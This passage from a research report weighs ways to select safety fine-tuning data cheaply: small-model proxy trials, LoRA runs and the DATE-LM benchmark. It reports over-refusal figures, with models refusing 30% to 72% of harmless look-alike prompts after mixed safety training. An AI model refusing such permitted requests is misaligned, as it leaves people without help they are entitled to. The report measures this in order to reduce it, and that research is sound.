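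Another way to save compute is to run the trial on a smaller model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for choosing pretraining data. They trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets, then checked how often results from a small model correctly predicted which of two datasets was better for a 1-billion-parameter model. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters were right for about 80% of the 300 possible pairs. Training these models took about 2% of the compute used for the larger ones, because the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size.

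Some of those pairs were probably easy to rank. Small trials may be less reliable when a method beats random selection by only a point or two, because the difference is harder to detect. Predictability also varied by benchmark. For several benchmarks, small trials worked better when they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. A safety trial could similarly measure the probability of a refusal, but *DataDecide* tested neither safety nor fine-tuning. In general instruction tuning, Diddee and Ippolito found that LoRA runs, which use less compute, did not predict the IFEval scores of fully trained models.

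In one encouraging case, results from Gupta and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model would have correctly predicted that choosing the hardest prompts lowers harmful compliance and raises over-refusal in their 8-billion-parameter model. They would have overestimated the amount of over-refusal, since the smaller model refused 52% to 72% of harmless look-alikes after mixed training, compared with 30% to 51% for the larger one.

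A team can use a shared benchmark to screen out weak scores before buying any responses. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides fixed pools, trained models, training scripts and a public leaderboard, so researchers can compare scores under the same conditions. In the fine-tuning test, LESS did slightly worse than the average of three random draws on MMLU, GSM8K and BBH. RDS+ beat that average by 2.2 points on MMLU and 1.3 on BBH, and tied with it on GSM8K. These tests don't measure how safe a model becomes after training on the selected data.

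*DATE-LM* also includes a safety test that is closer to the team's problem. A method has to find the unsafe examples in a set of about 10,000, of which fewer than 100 are unsafe. Jiao and colleagues grade its ranking by average precision, where 1 is perfect. An embedding-similarity method using Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99. When the set also contained safe refusals of harmful requests, its score fell to 0.59 because it did not reliably distinguish the refusals from harmful answers. The score of WildGuard, a safety classifier, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The team can run a similar check on its own score using a few hundred labelled examples.
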